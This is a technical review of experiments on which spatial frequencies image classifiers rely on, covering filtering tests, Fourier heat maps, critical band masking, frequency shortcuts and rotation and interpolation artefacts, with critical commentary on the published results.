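| Random mask | 28.27 | 28.29 | 9.86 | 7.89 |
| All three | 2.04 | 1.88 | 2.95 | 2.93 |

The published table lists a difference of 7.89 points for the 92-layer network trained on randomly masked SVHN images, but the error rates in the same table, 2.04% and 11.90%, differ by 9.86 points. The larger differences between the two depths are about two points, and with only one random seed, they could be due to depth or chance. Both networks are also very deep and share a design, so the comparison provides little evidence about shallower ones. Abello and colleagues compared two depths in each of three families of convolutional network, on a face-recognition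 dataset, and also found that depth barely mattered.

### What a network can learn from a single band

Yin and colleagues filtered images much more severely to find out how little of a picture a network needs. They trained and tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was above 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left, even though the photographs looked like simple blobs of colour. It reached 50% on photographs that kept only the highest frequencies and looked almost blank. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would score 0.1%.

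Both low and high frequencies therefore carry a lot of information about the label. Some filtered images look almost blank to people partly because their contrast is low, but a network doesn't have a person's contrast threshold. Its weights can amplify a brightness difference of a thousandth as easily as one of a tenth.

These filters fail the condition that people must still recognise the object, so the scores measure what information is available in the pictures, not what an ordinary ImageNet network uses. Yin and colleagues argue that networks are likely to use such patterns because they help on ordinary test images and nothing in ordinary training discourages their use. This is plausible, but checking it requires a network trained on unfiltered images.

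Wang and colleagues tested an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They split test images at a radius of 12 and presented eight for which the network correctly classified the original and the high-frequency part, which people can barely see, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. These examples show that this can happen, but not that it is common. Jo and Bengio's ordinary network still classified about 77% of low-pass images correctly at a similar radius, so most images probably don't follow this pattern.

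In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained new networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of each image, then tested them on the original test set, where random guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

| Radius of the split | Accuracy on originals after training on frequencies inside it | Accuracy on originals after training on frequencies outside it |
|---|---|---|
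| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Every network in the table classified at least 93% of its own training images correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies generalise much better than high ones. But the networks trained on high frequencies may have failed because they memorised their training images, or because they learned real patterns that stopped working once the much stronger low frequencies came back. Testing them on new high-pass images would separate the two explanations. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet result shows that real high-frequency patterns can exist, though in much larger pictures.

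The low-frequency results are also worse than Jo and Bengio's. An ordinary network scored 85.6% in Wang and colleagues' set-up, so training on images filtered at radius 12 lowered accuracy on the originals by about ten points. In Jo and Bengio's experiment, training at radius 11 lowered it by about one point. How well learning transfers from filtered images to originals therefore depends on more than the filter. The networks, the training method and the scaling of the filtered pixels all differed between the two experiments, and any of these could be responsible.

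During ordinary training, the network seems to learn low frequencies first. As it trained, Wang and colleagues tested it on low-pass copies of its training images. After one pass through the data, it classified about 40% of the copies correctly at a radius of 4. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network could learn them only by memorising, it learned almost nothing that worked at that radius. They suggest that low frequencies reduce the training error fastest because people chose the labels, and low-frequency patterns match what people see.

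### Training a network to rely on low frequencies

Instead of filtering the training images, Krishnamachari and colleagues changed what the training algorithm rewards. Their method, Fourier regularisation, adds a penalty for being sensitive to unwanted frequencies. The training images keep their full spectrum. For each one, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is the error measure that training tries to reduce, and the gradient gives how much it would change if each pixel changed slightly.
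2. Average the gradient over the colour channels and take its Fourier transform. With the scaling used in this report's formula, the transform preserves lengths, so the result is the gradient with respect to the image's spectrum. It gives the effect on the loss of slightly changing each grating.
3. Add up the squared magnitudes in rings around the centre, and divide each ring's sum by the total. This gives $P_k$, the share of the network's sensitivity that falls at $k$ cycles per image.
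4. Add the shares in the unwanted rings to the loss.

To favour low frequencies in an image $N$ pixels wide, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_{k>N/6}P_k$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, 0.5 in the main experiments. In a 32-pixel image, $N/6$ is about 5.3, so the penalty covers everything above 5 cycles. Other versions penalise everything outside the middle third of the range or everything below the top third, and one rewards spreading sensitivity evenly over all the rings. Because the penalty is itself a function of a gradient, each training step needs an extra round of gradient computation.

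The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 when only the test images are low-pass filtered. For comparison, it includes results for adversarial training, which uses images with small changes chosen to mislead the network, and for training with random pixel noise.

| Training | Unfiltered | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
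| Regularised towards low frequencies | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |
| Regularised towards middle frequencies | 90.6% | 86.3% | 71.5% | 46.2% |
| Regularised towards high frequencies | 93.5% | 76.4% | 34.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| With pixel noise | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |

At a radius of 11, the ordinary network lost 16.8 points of accuracy, close to the 18.15 that Jo and Bengio measured with a much deeper network. Accuracy fell sharply between radius 11 and radius 7, so testing at a single radius can be very misleading about how much a network depends on fine detail.

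At a filter radius of 5, which left about 8% of the modes, the ordinary network scored 18.6% and the network regularised towards low frequencies scored 78.3%. The filtered images therefore still contained enough information for a network to classify most of them. This cutoff suits the regularised network best, because its penalty starts just above 5 cycles. The test confirms that penalising small-scale sensitivity changes which frequencies a network can use when a whole band is removed.

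The change lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images and by 13.7 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Training on filtered images looks better when the filter is mild and known in advance. Jo and Bengio's low-pass network scored 92.9% on images filtered at radius 11 and 93.7% on the original images, though it used a different architecture. Training on filtered images works badly for higher bands. Krishnamachari and colleagues got about 33% on original images after training on a middle band alone and about 15% after training on high frequencies alone. The regularised versions reached 90.6% and 93.5%.

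Three other convolutional networks behaved similarly at radius 5. The low-frequency penalty raised accuracy from 24.0% to 68.3% for EfficientNet-B0, from 18.3% to 67.4% for MobileNetV2 and from 16.4% to 69.0% for DenseNet, but lowered their accuracy on unfiltered images by 6 to 11 points. The version of the penalty that spreads sensitivity evenly raised ResNet-50 to 45.0% at this radius but left EfficientNet-B0 almost unchanged at 24.1%.

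### Resolution, architecture and task

For larger photographs, regularising a network towards low frequencies barely reduced its accuracy on unfiltered images. On 25 ImageNet classes at 224 pixels, the ordinary ResNet-50 of Krishnamachari and colleagues scored 84.6% and the regularised one 84.4%. Filtering at a radius of 37 reduced these scores to 77.2% and 83.0%, and filtering at 20 reduced them to 54.2% and 67.8%. A radius of 37 keeps only a third of the frequency range along each axis, yet it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy less than half as much as keeping two-thirds of the range did on CIFAR-10.

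Abello and colleagues found a related pattern when they filtered only the test images. They divided the spectrum into bands with equal power and removed one band at a time on four datasets. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which have 32-pixel images, removing middle or fairly high bands reduced accuracy most. On animal photographs from ImageNet and on faces, both at 160 pixels, removing the lower bands tended to reduce accuracy more. Accuracy varied across the bands in much the same way for all three families of network they tested (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet).

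These datasets differ in subject as well as image size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of resolution. Şirin and colleagues isolated it by shrinking the same pictures. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and removed one diagonal of its coefficients at a time. On GTOS, a dataset of 40 kinds of ground surface, they attributed 28% of accuracy to the lowest-frequency component at 224 pixels, 41% at 112 and 47% at 56.

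That component is the average brightness of each colour channel, a single number per channel. Removing it from the test images alone greatly reduced the ordinary network's accuracy. But when Şirin and colleagues also removed it from the training images, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 69.0% to 76.0%, averaged over six training settings. In the formula above, the part of the drop that remains after retraining is therefore minus 7 points. Deleting part of a picture can't add information about its label, so the ordinary network must have been using the information in the full images poorly. The average brightness and colour of a patch of ground probably depend as much on the light as on the surface.

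Removing a few of the lowest-frequency components during training and testing also helped networks classify tissue scans and fabrics and tell photographs from AI-generated images, raising accuracy by up to about 10 points. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 0.6 points, barely more than the variation between training runs. The tests covered two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V3, and two sizes of vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. Accuracy improved in 10 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, and both exceptions were transformers classifying fabrics.

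Şirin and colleagues give Jo and Bengio's CIFAR-10 radius as 4.25, but that was the SVHN radius, and the CIFAR-10 radius was 11. This matters when comparing the two sets of results, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network performs very differently at a radius of 11 than at one near 4.

Şirin and colleagues kept large pretrained networks fixed and trained only a final layer on filtered images of the ground surfaces. Removing the lowest-frequency components raised DINOv2's accuracy by up to 1.5 points, made little difference to DINOv3 at first, and sharply reduced the accuracy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Since most of each network never trained on filtered images, this experiment is closer to filtering only the test images than to retraining the whole network. The drop for CLIP shows that its existing features need those frequencies, but a CLIP trained without them might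 not.

Transformers may also be more easily misled by low-frequency changes than convolutional networks are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, low-pass filtered test images for four convolutional networks (ResNet-18, WRN-28-10, VGG-16 and DenseNet) and three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B). They compared accuracy on ordinary images and on adversarial ones, which carry small changes designed to cause errors. With only low frequencies left, the convolutional networks did about equally well on both, while the transformers did 10 to 20 points worse on the adversarial images, so part of what misled the transformers lay in the low frequencies. However, each network faced changes designed specifically against it, so the networks were not all tested on the same adversarial images.

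Some large transformers lose little accuracy when images lose fine detail. Wolff and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model, ViT-H-14, on pictures from 16 everyday categories without retraining it. Accuracy fell from 78% to 75% when they shrank the images to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, and to 72% with the Gaussian blur that made the model's errors most human-like. These averages include pictures that already had other distortions, such as added noise. People averaged 72% on the same pictures. While the model's accuracy fell, its agreement with people on which pictures they got wrong rose from 0.28 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between people was 0.43.

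Broad categories probably make filtered images easier to classify, because a blurred aeroplane is still easy to tell from a blurred dog. Telling aircraft apart is harder. In *Plug, Play, and Fortify*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) filtered a dataset of 30 aircraft classes in 14 ways and measured the accuracy of ResNet-18 on each version. The network received a 518-pixel photograph and a depth map that another model had estimated from it. Accuracy was 68.1% without filtering.

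| Kernel width in pixels | Low-pass | High-pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72.3% | 62.9% |
| 9 | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| 17 | 44.5% | 55.4% |
| 31 | 22.7% | 51.7% |
| 51 | 15.4% | 48.3% |

A slight blur improved accuracy, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the removal of noise too fine to see. Heavier blurring eliminated most of the accuracy, while high-pass filtering reduced it gradually. They conclude that fine-grained classification depends mainly on high frequencies.

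The low-pass results alone support this, but comparing the two columns is risky. The usual way to make a high-pass image is to subtract a blurred copy from the original. A wider kernel then leaves more of the picture, so accuracy should rise with kernel width, but here it fell. The two filters may therefore have had quite different cutoffs at the same kernel width. Stating both cutoffs in cycles per image would have shown whether they did.

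## Finding which frequencies a classifier depends on

A low-pass test with a single cutoff removes hundreds of frequencies at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Krishnamachari and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network lost most of its accuracy when the cutoff radius fell from 11 to 7, which removed another 228 frequencies covering every direction. The accuracy is also averaged over ten classes, so it wouldn't reveal that a network needs fine detail for one class and none for another. Finer methods test single frequencies or narrow bands, or look at each class separately.

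### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues add one grating at a time to the test images and record how often the network then makes a mistake. For each position $(i,j)$ in the spectrum, the method works as follows:

1. Build a grating $U_{i,j}$ whose spectrum is zero everywhere except at $(i,j)$ and at the partner mode on the opposite side of the centre. Scale it so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, is 1.
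2. Add it to a test image $X$ at a chosen strength $v$, with a random sign $r$ of $+1$ or $-1$, separately for each colour channel:

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

3. Repeat this for many images and colour the point $(i,j)$ by the error rate.

The resulting image is a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at its centre. Every grating has the same norm, so differences in error come from the frequency and direction of the stripes.

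The norm was 4 for CIFAR-10, a typical change of 0.125 in each of the 1,024 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so the stripes are easy to see. For ImageNet it was 15.7, or about 0.07 per pixel. A CIFAR-10 map needs only 514 different gratings because partner modes share the same grating. Yin and colleagues tested each grating on 1,000 images. The ImageNet maps cover the central 63 by 63 modes and use all 50,000 validation images, which takes about 99 million classifications per network.

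An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise (random noise added to every pixel) and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors at higher frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. The ImageNet maps, which don't include an adversarially trained network, show the same pattern for noise training. The third ImageNet map, for a network trained with AutoAugment (an automatically chosen mixture of image transformations), has the largest area of low error around the centre.

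The trade-off also appears with more realistic corruptions, such as those in CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives accuracy for common corruptions, averaged over five strengths. Noise and blur mostly change high frequencies, while fog and lowered contrast mostly change low ones.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
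|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Lowered contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

On ImageNet, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 45% to 70% but lowered it under fog from 57% to 47%. AutoAugment improved both, so the trade-off isn't unavoidable. (Yin and colleagues left out its brightness and contrast operations, which would have given it an unfair advantage on this test.)

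A network's heat map doesn't always predict how well it will handle a real corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise that matches fog's average strength at each frequency. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, as expected, but its accuracy on real fog fell, from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest strength. The phases of real fog line up to form smooth patches, while those of fog noise are random. A test that adds one grating at a time can't capture this difference.

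*Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses these maps to compare pruned networks, which have had many of their weights removed. It reduces each CIFAR-10 map to two numbers, one for low frequencies and one for the rest. The low frequencies are the 145 of 1,024 modes inside the diamond $|i|+|j|\le 8$, so the second number averages over very different frequencies.

### Critical band masking

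A heat map uses one strength of noise, and a network that fails everywhere at that strength produces a map with no detail. Critical band masking varies the strength as well. Researchers first developed it to study hearing and later used it to find the spatial frequencies people need for reading letters. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, applied it to photographs, with 14 people and 76 pretrained networks:

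1. Crop each ImageNet photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, convert it to grey and reduce its contrast to 20%, which leaves room to add noise without clipping.
2. Add noise confined to a band one octave wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency). There are seven bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image, and four noise strengths, with standard deviations of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16.
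3. Have the person or network choose one of 16 everyday categories. People could look for as long as they liked.
4. For each band, find the threshold, the noise strength at which accuracy falls to 50%.
5. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the seven thresholds. This curve is the observer's "channel".

Before the fit, each threshold becomes a whole number. A threshold of 0.16 counts as 1, 0.08 as 2, 0.04 as 3 and 0.02 as 4, while 0 means that even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%. Higher numbers therefore mean greater sensitivity. With the bands numbered from $x=0$ to $x=6$, the curve is

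$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Its width at half its height, in octaves, is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$, and its centre lies at $1.75\times 2^{\mu}$ cycles per image.

For ResNet-50, the fit gave $A=3.51$, $\mu=4.49$ and $\sigma=1.69$. The width is $2\times1.69\times1.177=3.98$ octaves, and the centre is $1.75\times2^{4.49}\approx39$ cycles. For the averaged human data, $A=4.00$, $\mu=4.50$ and $\sigma=0.42$, which gives a width of 0.99 octaves and a centre of 39.6 cycles. People and ResNet-50 thus share a centre, but the network's channel is four times as wide. Putting these values back into the formula gives the height of each curve in each band:

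| Band centre, cycles per image | 1.75 | 3.5 | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 | 112 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Noise at 14 or 112 cycles hardly affected people, even at full strength, but ResNet-50 failed at about a third of that strength. In the two bands where people were sensitive, the network failed at a noise level of about 0.03, compared with 0.08 for people.

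The one-octave width for humans is uncertain because only two bands have heights above zero, and many narrow curves would pass through those two points. The peak of 4 lies between those bands, where there are no measurements. Fitting each person's data separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

Subramanian and colleagues describe the network channels as two to four times as wide as the human one, but the widths they report range from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer (ViT-B) to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is nearly six times the human width. Their published fit parameters imply still larger values, up to 8.9 octaves for SqueezeNet, which is wider than the seven octaves tested. About 1,100 images are spread over 29 conditions, so each condition has fewer than 40, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 8 points.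 The thresholds are also so coarse that ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have identical fits, as do ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Small differences between networks therefore mean little, but the gap between people and networks is too large for these limitations to explain.

Adversarial training appeared to widen the channel further, though clearly so only at the stronger settings. The published parameters for ResNet-50 give a width of 4.5 octaves without it, then 4.6, 3.9, 3.9, 4.9 and 6.4 octaves as the training strength rises from 0.01 to 0.25. Most of the widening is at low frequencies, where Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial training did harm. The gain they found at high frequencies doesn't appear here.

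Some of the widening may come from the 50% threshold. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less accurate, and the three trained most strongly scored below 50% on the grey, low-contrast pictures even without noise. When a network starts just above 50%, a little noise in any band pushes its accuracy below the threshold, which makes the curve flat and wide. Subramanian and colleagues measured thresholds relative to each network's noise-free accuracy and got very similar channels, but only for a fraction of the networks.

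### Whether a narrower channel would help

Subramanian and colleagues suggested that networks with narrower, more human-like channels might be more robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested a version of this idea. They began with networks trained to match activity recorded in the human visual cortex, because this training makes networks harder to fool with adversarial changes.

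Adversarial attacks are another way to measure frequency reliance. An attack can make only limited changes to an image's pixels, so it should concentrate them on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. The power spectrum of successful attacks then shows which frequencies those are, without choosing bands in advance. Across the brain-matched networks and their controls, the share of attack power in the human channel, 28 to 56 cycles per image, rose with robustness (rank correlation 0.98). So did the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87), while the share between 56 and 112 cycles fell (−0.81).

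Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same robustness directly. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions whose phases were scrambled outside a chosen band, which pushed the networks to rely on that band. Favouring the human channel did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favouring low frequencies improved it modestly, even though this shifted the profile much further than brain matching had. The human-like profile is therefore probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust, although a correlation of 0.98 had strongly suggested that the profile was the cause.

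### Frequency shortcuts for single classes

All the results so far are averages over classes. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that a network uses to recognise one particular class. They remove one frequency from every image of the class, measure how much the loss rises, and restore that frequency before removing the next. They then filter the whole test set to keep only the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most.

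After filtering, the true positive rate is the share of images from the class that the network still recognises, and the false positive rate is the share of images from other classes that it now assigns to this class. If the true positive rate is high and the false positive rate is low, the network can recognise the class from the chosen frequencies without confusing other classes with it. If both rates are high, the network gives the label to almost any image that contains those frequencies, which Wang and colleagues count as a shortcut.

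They worked with ImageNet-10, a subset of ten ImageNet classes. These are some of the results on the filtered images:

| Network | Class | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-18 | Siamese cat | 80% | 4% |
| ResNet-18, trained on restyled images | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |
| ResNet-50 | Container ship | 70% | 23% |
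| VGG-16 | Container ship | 70% | 42% |

On unfiltered images, the false positive rate was at most 2.4% in each of these cases. Training on restyled images, whose textures had been replaced to encourage the use of shape, produced the strongest shortcut in the table. AutoAugment weakened the shortcuts for zebras and container ships, lowering their true positive rates to 26% and 18%.

A high false positive rate could also occur because an image with 95% of its frequencies missing is unlike anything in the training set, and a network may tend to predict one particular class for such images. Applying random filters of the same size would show how often the network predicts that class when the remaining frequencies are chosen at random.

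The frequencies that become shortcuts depend on the dataset. In an experiment with artificial images, Wang and colleagues gave one class frequencies from a single band and spread the other classes' frequencies over several bands. ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first, even when its band was the highest. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the common finding that networks learn low frequencies first. In *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that the finding is often about how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes, which is a different kind of frequency. For spatial frequency, the order depends on the data, and networks usually learn low frequencies first because those frequencies dominate most photographs.

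### Searching all of ImageNet

Testing every frequency for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take an estimated 8,500 hours on one graphics processor. It can also miss frequencies that matter only in combination. If either of two frequencies is enough for the classifier to recognize a class, removing one at a time has no effect, and both get a low rank.

In 2025, three of the same researchers introduced a hierarchical search that takes about 220 hours. Wang and colleagues divide the spectrum into large patches, pick 60% of them at random, and measure the loss for each class on images that keep only those patches. After hundreds of random picks, they take the best ones for each class, divide them into smaller patches, and again keep 60%. Six stages leave $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of the frequencies. On ImageNet-10, the search found sets of frequencies that gave ResNet-18 a true positive rate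 of 90% for oxen and 88% for airliners, compared with 2% and 8% for the sets found by the older method.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a true positive rate above a given threshold when the images kept only the 5% of frequencies chosen for each class. CCT is a compact transformer.

| Network | Above 10% | Above 50% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
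| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 3 |

These networks therefore have few strong shortcuts and many weak ones. The counts also depend heavily on how many frequencies remain. When 22% remain, between 642 and 890 classes pass the 50% threshold, but the pictures look almost normal, so passing is little evidence of a shortcut.

For ResNet-18, the only class above 90% is "window screen". The network recognised 66% of the full pictures in this class and 94% of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the network relying mainly on a few simple features for the class. But an image made from a few scattered frequencies tends to look like a mesh of stripes, and a network might label many such images "window screen", whatever they originally showed. The 2025 study reports only true positive rates for ImageNet, so its results can't rule this out.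 The false positive rate, which the 2023 study did report, would show whether the network mislabels other filtered images this way.

### How a shortcut can make generalisation look better

A network can score well on new kinds of images because they contain the same shortcut as its training images. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 study, classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on new photographs and corrupted images, which mostly keep texture, but worse on cartoons and paintings. CCT had by far the most shortcut classes. It beat ResNet-50 on corrupted images by 57.7% to 48.9%, although the two were within half a point of each other on ordinary images. Someone who tested only on corrupted images would have concluded that CCT had learned better features in general. The comparison between classes shows only a correlation, because classes with a distinctive texture may be easier for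 other reasons.

To examine this question, the 2023 study used a test set of drawings, paintings, toys and other renditions in which each ImageNet-10 class has a related class. For example, fishing vessels are paired with container ships, and horses with zebras. ResNet-18 labelled 43% of fishing vessels as container ships, above its average of 37% across all ten classes, but only 3% of horses as zebras. Wang and colleagues conclude that the new images still contained the ship shortcut but lacked the stripes needed for the zebra shortcut.

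Both halves of this argument have problems. A person wouldn't call a horse a zebra either, so the 3% isn't clearly a failure. When the new images were filtered to keep only the container-ship frequencies, ResNet-18 gave the ship label to 21% of the fishing vessels and 34% of everything else. Those frequencies no longer helped it tell ships from other things, so they probably don't explain its 43% on the full images. The general warning still holds, and filtering the new test set this way is a good check on whether a particular score comes from a shortcut.

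### Removing a band compared with adding noise to it

Shortcut searches remove frequencies, while heat maps and band masking add noise. Removing a band shows whether the network can classify images correctly without it, and adding noise shows whether false information in that band can change its output. For example, if a network can recognise dogs from either of two bands, removing one has no effect because the other is enough, but strong noise in either band might still change the output.

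The two can also give different results because photographs have more power at low frequencies than at high ones. Yin and colleagues found that removing low frequencies hurt accuracy much more than removing high ones, though they used networks trained on severely filtered images. Yet in their heat maps, noise did the least damage at the lowest frequencies. Under the inverse-square law, a photograph's amplitude at 1 cycle is 16 times its amplitude at 16 cycles. A grating of fixed norm is therefore much smaller relative to the photograph's own content at 1 cycle than at 16, so a network can rely heavily on low frequencies and still be little affected by a small change to them.

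Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, made a more even comparison between removing a frequency band and adding noise to it. They tested language models that accept images, and adjusted both changes so that every altered image differed from its original by the same average pixel error, whichever band they altered. They first measured each model's contrast sensitivity, which is higher when the model can detect fainter patterns. They showed the model single-band noise patterns at 160 contrast levels and asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" The threshold is the contrast at which half the answers are yes, and sensitivity is one divided by the threshold.

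Published results comparing band removal with added noise cover two of the eight models tested for contrast sensitivity, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. At equal pixel error, classification accuracy fell most near the frequency where the model was most sensitive, whether a frequency band was removed or had noise added to it. Noise lowered accuracy more than removal did. Both models belong to the same family and have a clear peak in sensitivity. Models with a flat sensitivity curve would be a harder test of whether the two methods agree on which frequencies matter.

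The sensitivity curves also have weaknesses. Some models changed their answers when Hernández-Cámara and colleagues reworded the question, and the 25 wordings included "Is there a noise on the image?", which is arguably a different question. A model that tends to say yes will also seem more sensitive than it is, because the fitted curve assumes no yes answers at zero contrast. None of the models matched both the shape and the height of the human curve. The correlation in shape ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5VL-7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5VL-3B. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) compares a network's internal features instead of asking it questions, and many of the networks it covers were much less sensitive than people at low frequencies.

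When a network relies extremely heavily on low frequencies, removing them and adding noise to them can lead to the same conclusion. The texture classifiers of Şirin and colleagues, which got most of their accuracy from the lowest frequencies, lost up to 70% under light fog but very little under light blur. Retraining them without those frequencies improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%. In people, however, removing frequencies and masking them with noise are known to give different results, as Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge. A study that compares a network with people should therefore use the same method for both.

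The result depends on the score as well as the method. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), on vision systems for scientific images, removes the same seven octave bands that Subramanian and colleagues masked, but measures how far the network's probabilities for all the labels shift. This measure detects changes too small to alter the predicted label and doesn't require correct labels. It also counts shifts that would never cause a mistake, so it reflects how sensitive the network is to a band more than how much it relies on that band to classify correctly.

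### What each layer holds

All these tests treat the network as a whole. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, looked inside three vision transformers (two versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2) to find where information about frequency is available. They divided the spectrum into 12 rings and calculated the share of each picture's power in each ring, leaving out the average brightness. For several stages of each network, they fitted a linear formula on 8,000 images to predict these shares from the internal features, and tested it on 2,000 others. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true shares on ImageNet, averaged over the rings.

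| Stage | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Middle | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Last layer | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Output | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Frequency information was easiest to read in the middle of each network. CLIP's final step, which shortens the features so that they can be compared with text, lost no more of this information than randomly shortening them to the same length would. In DINOv2, the output was clearly worse than the last layer, but that comparison is between two summaries of the same layer, an average of the features of all the image patches and a single vector that the network learns to build.

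The information may still be present when the correlation is low, because a more complicated formula might recover it. A high correlation also doesn't mean that a classifier uses the information. The formula predicts only how much power each ring contains, and Kitessa and Zhao didn't test whether changing that power alters any label.

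## How to rotate and translate an image without adding other changes

Rotating or translating an image often changes its frequencies unintentionally. Software has to estimate brightness values between the original pixels, which usually blurs the image, and fill the parts of the frame that the image no longer covers. Blur and artificial borders can both lower a classifier's accuracy, so a drop in accuracy is evidence of sensitivity to orientation or position only if the experimenter has avoided or measured these side effects.

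### The coordinate formula

The formula is simplest with the origin at the centre of the image. In a 32-pixel image, the pixel centres then run from −15.5 to 15.5 along each axis, and the frame ends at 16. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate the image by an angle $\theta$ about its centre and then shift it by $(\delta u,\delta v)$ pixels. The pixel at $(u,v)$ moves to

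$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v$$

With a rotation of 30° and no shift, the corner pixel at (15.5, 15.5) moves to

$$u'=15.5\,(\cos 30^\circ-\sin 30^\circ)\approx 5.7,\qquad v'=15.5\,(\sin 30^\circ+\cos 30^\circ)\approx 21.2$$

Rotating a square image by 30° pushes about 15% of it out of the frame and leaves an equally large area of the frame empty.

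The order of rotation and translation matters. Shifting an image 3 pixels sideways and then rotating it by 30° moves it 2.6 pixels along one axis and 1.5 along the other. A positive angle means clockwise in some programs and anticlockwise in others, so it is worth testing the code on a picture of an arrow.

Software applies the formula in reverse. For each pixel of the new image, it subtracts the shift, rotates by $-\theta$ and looks up the brightness at that position in the original. This gives every new pixel exactly one value, whereas moving the original pixels to their new positions would leave gaps.

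### Interpolation and the blur it causes

Most of the positions looked up this way fall between pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which keeps the contrast of fine detail but makes slanted edges jagged. Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, giving more weight to closer ones. For a position a fraction $a$ of the way from column $i$ to column $i+1$, and a fraction $b$ of the way from row $j$ to row $j+1$, the brightness is

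$$(1-a)(1-b)\,x_{i,j}+(1-a)\,b\,x_{i,j+1}+a(1-b)\,x_{i+1,j}+ab\,x_{i+1,j+1}$$

*TSS* (2020), a paper on certifying how robust classifiers are to such transformations, uses this formula and sets everything outside the frame to zero. Bicubic interpolation uses 16 pixels, some with negative weights. It keeps more fine detail but can overshoot at sharp edges, so the result may need clipping.

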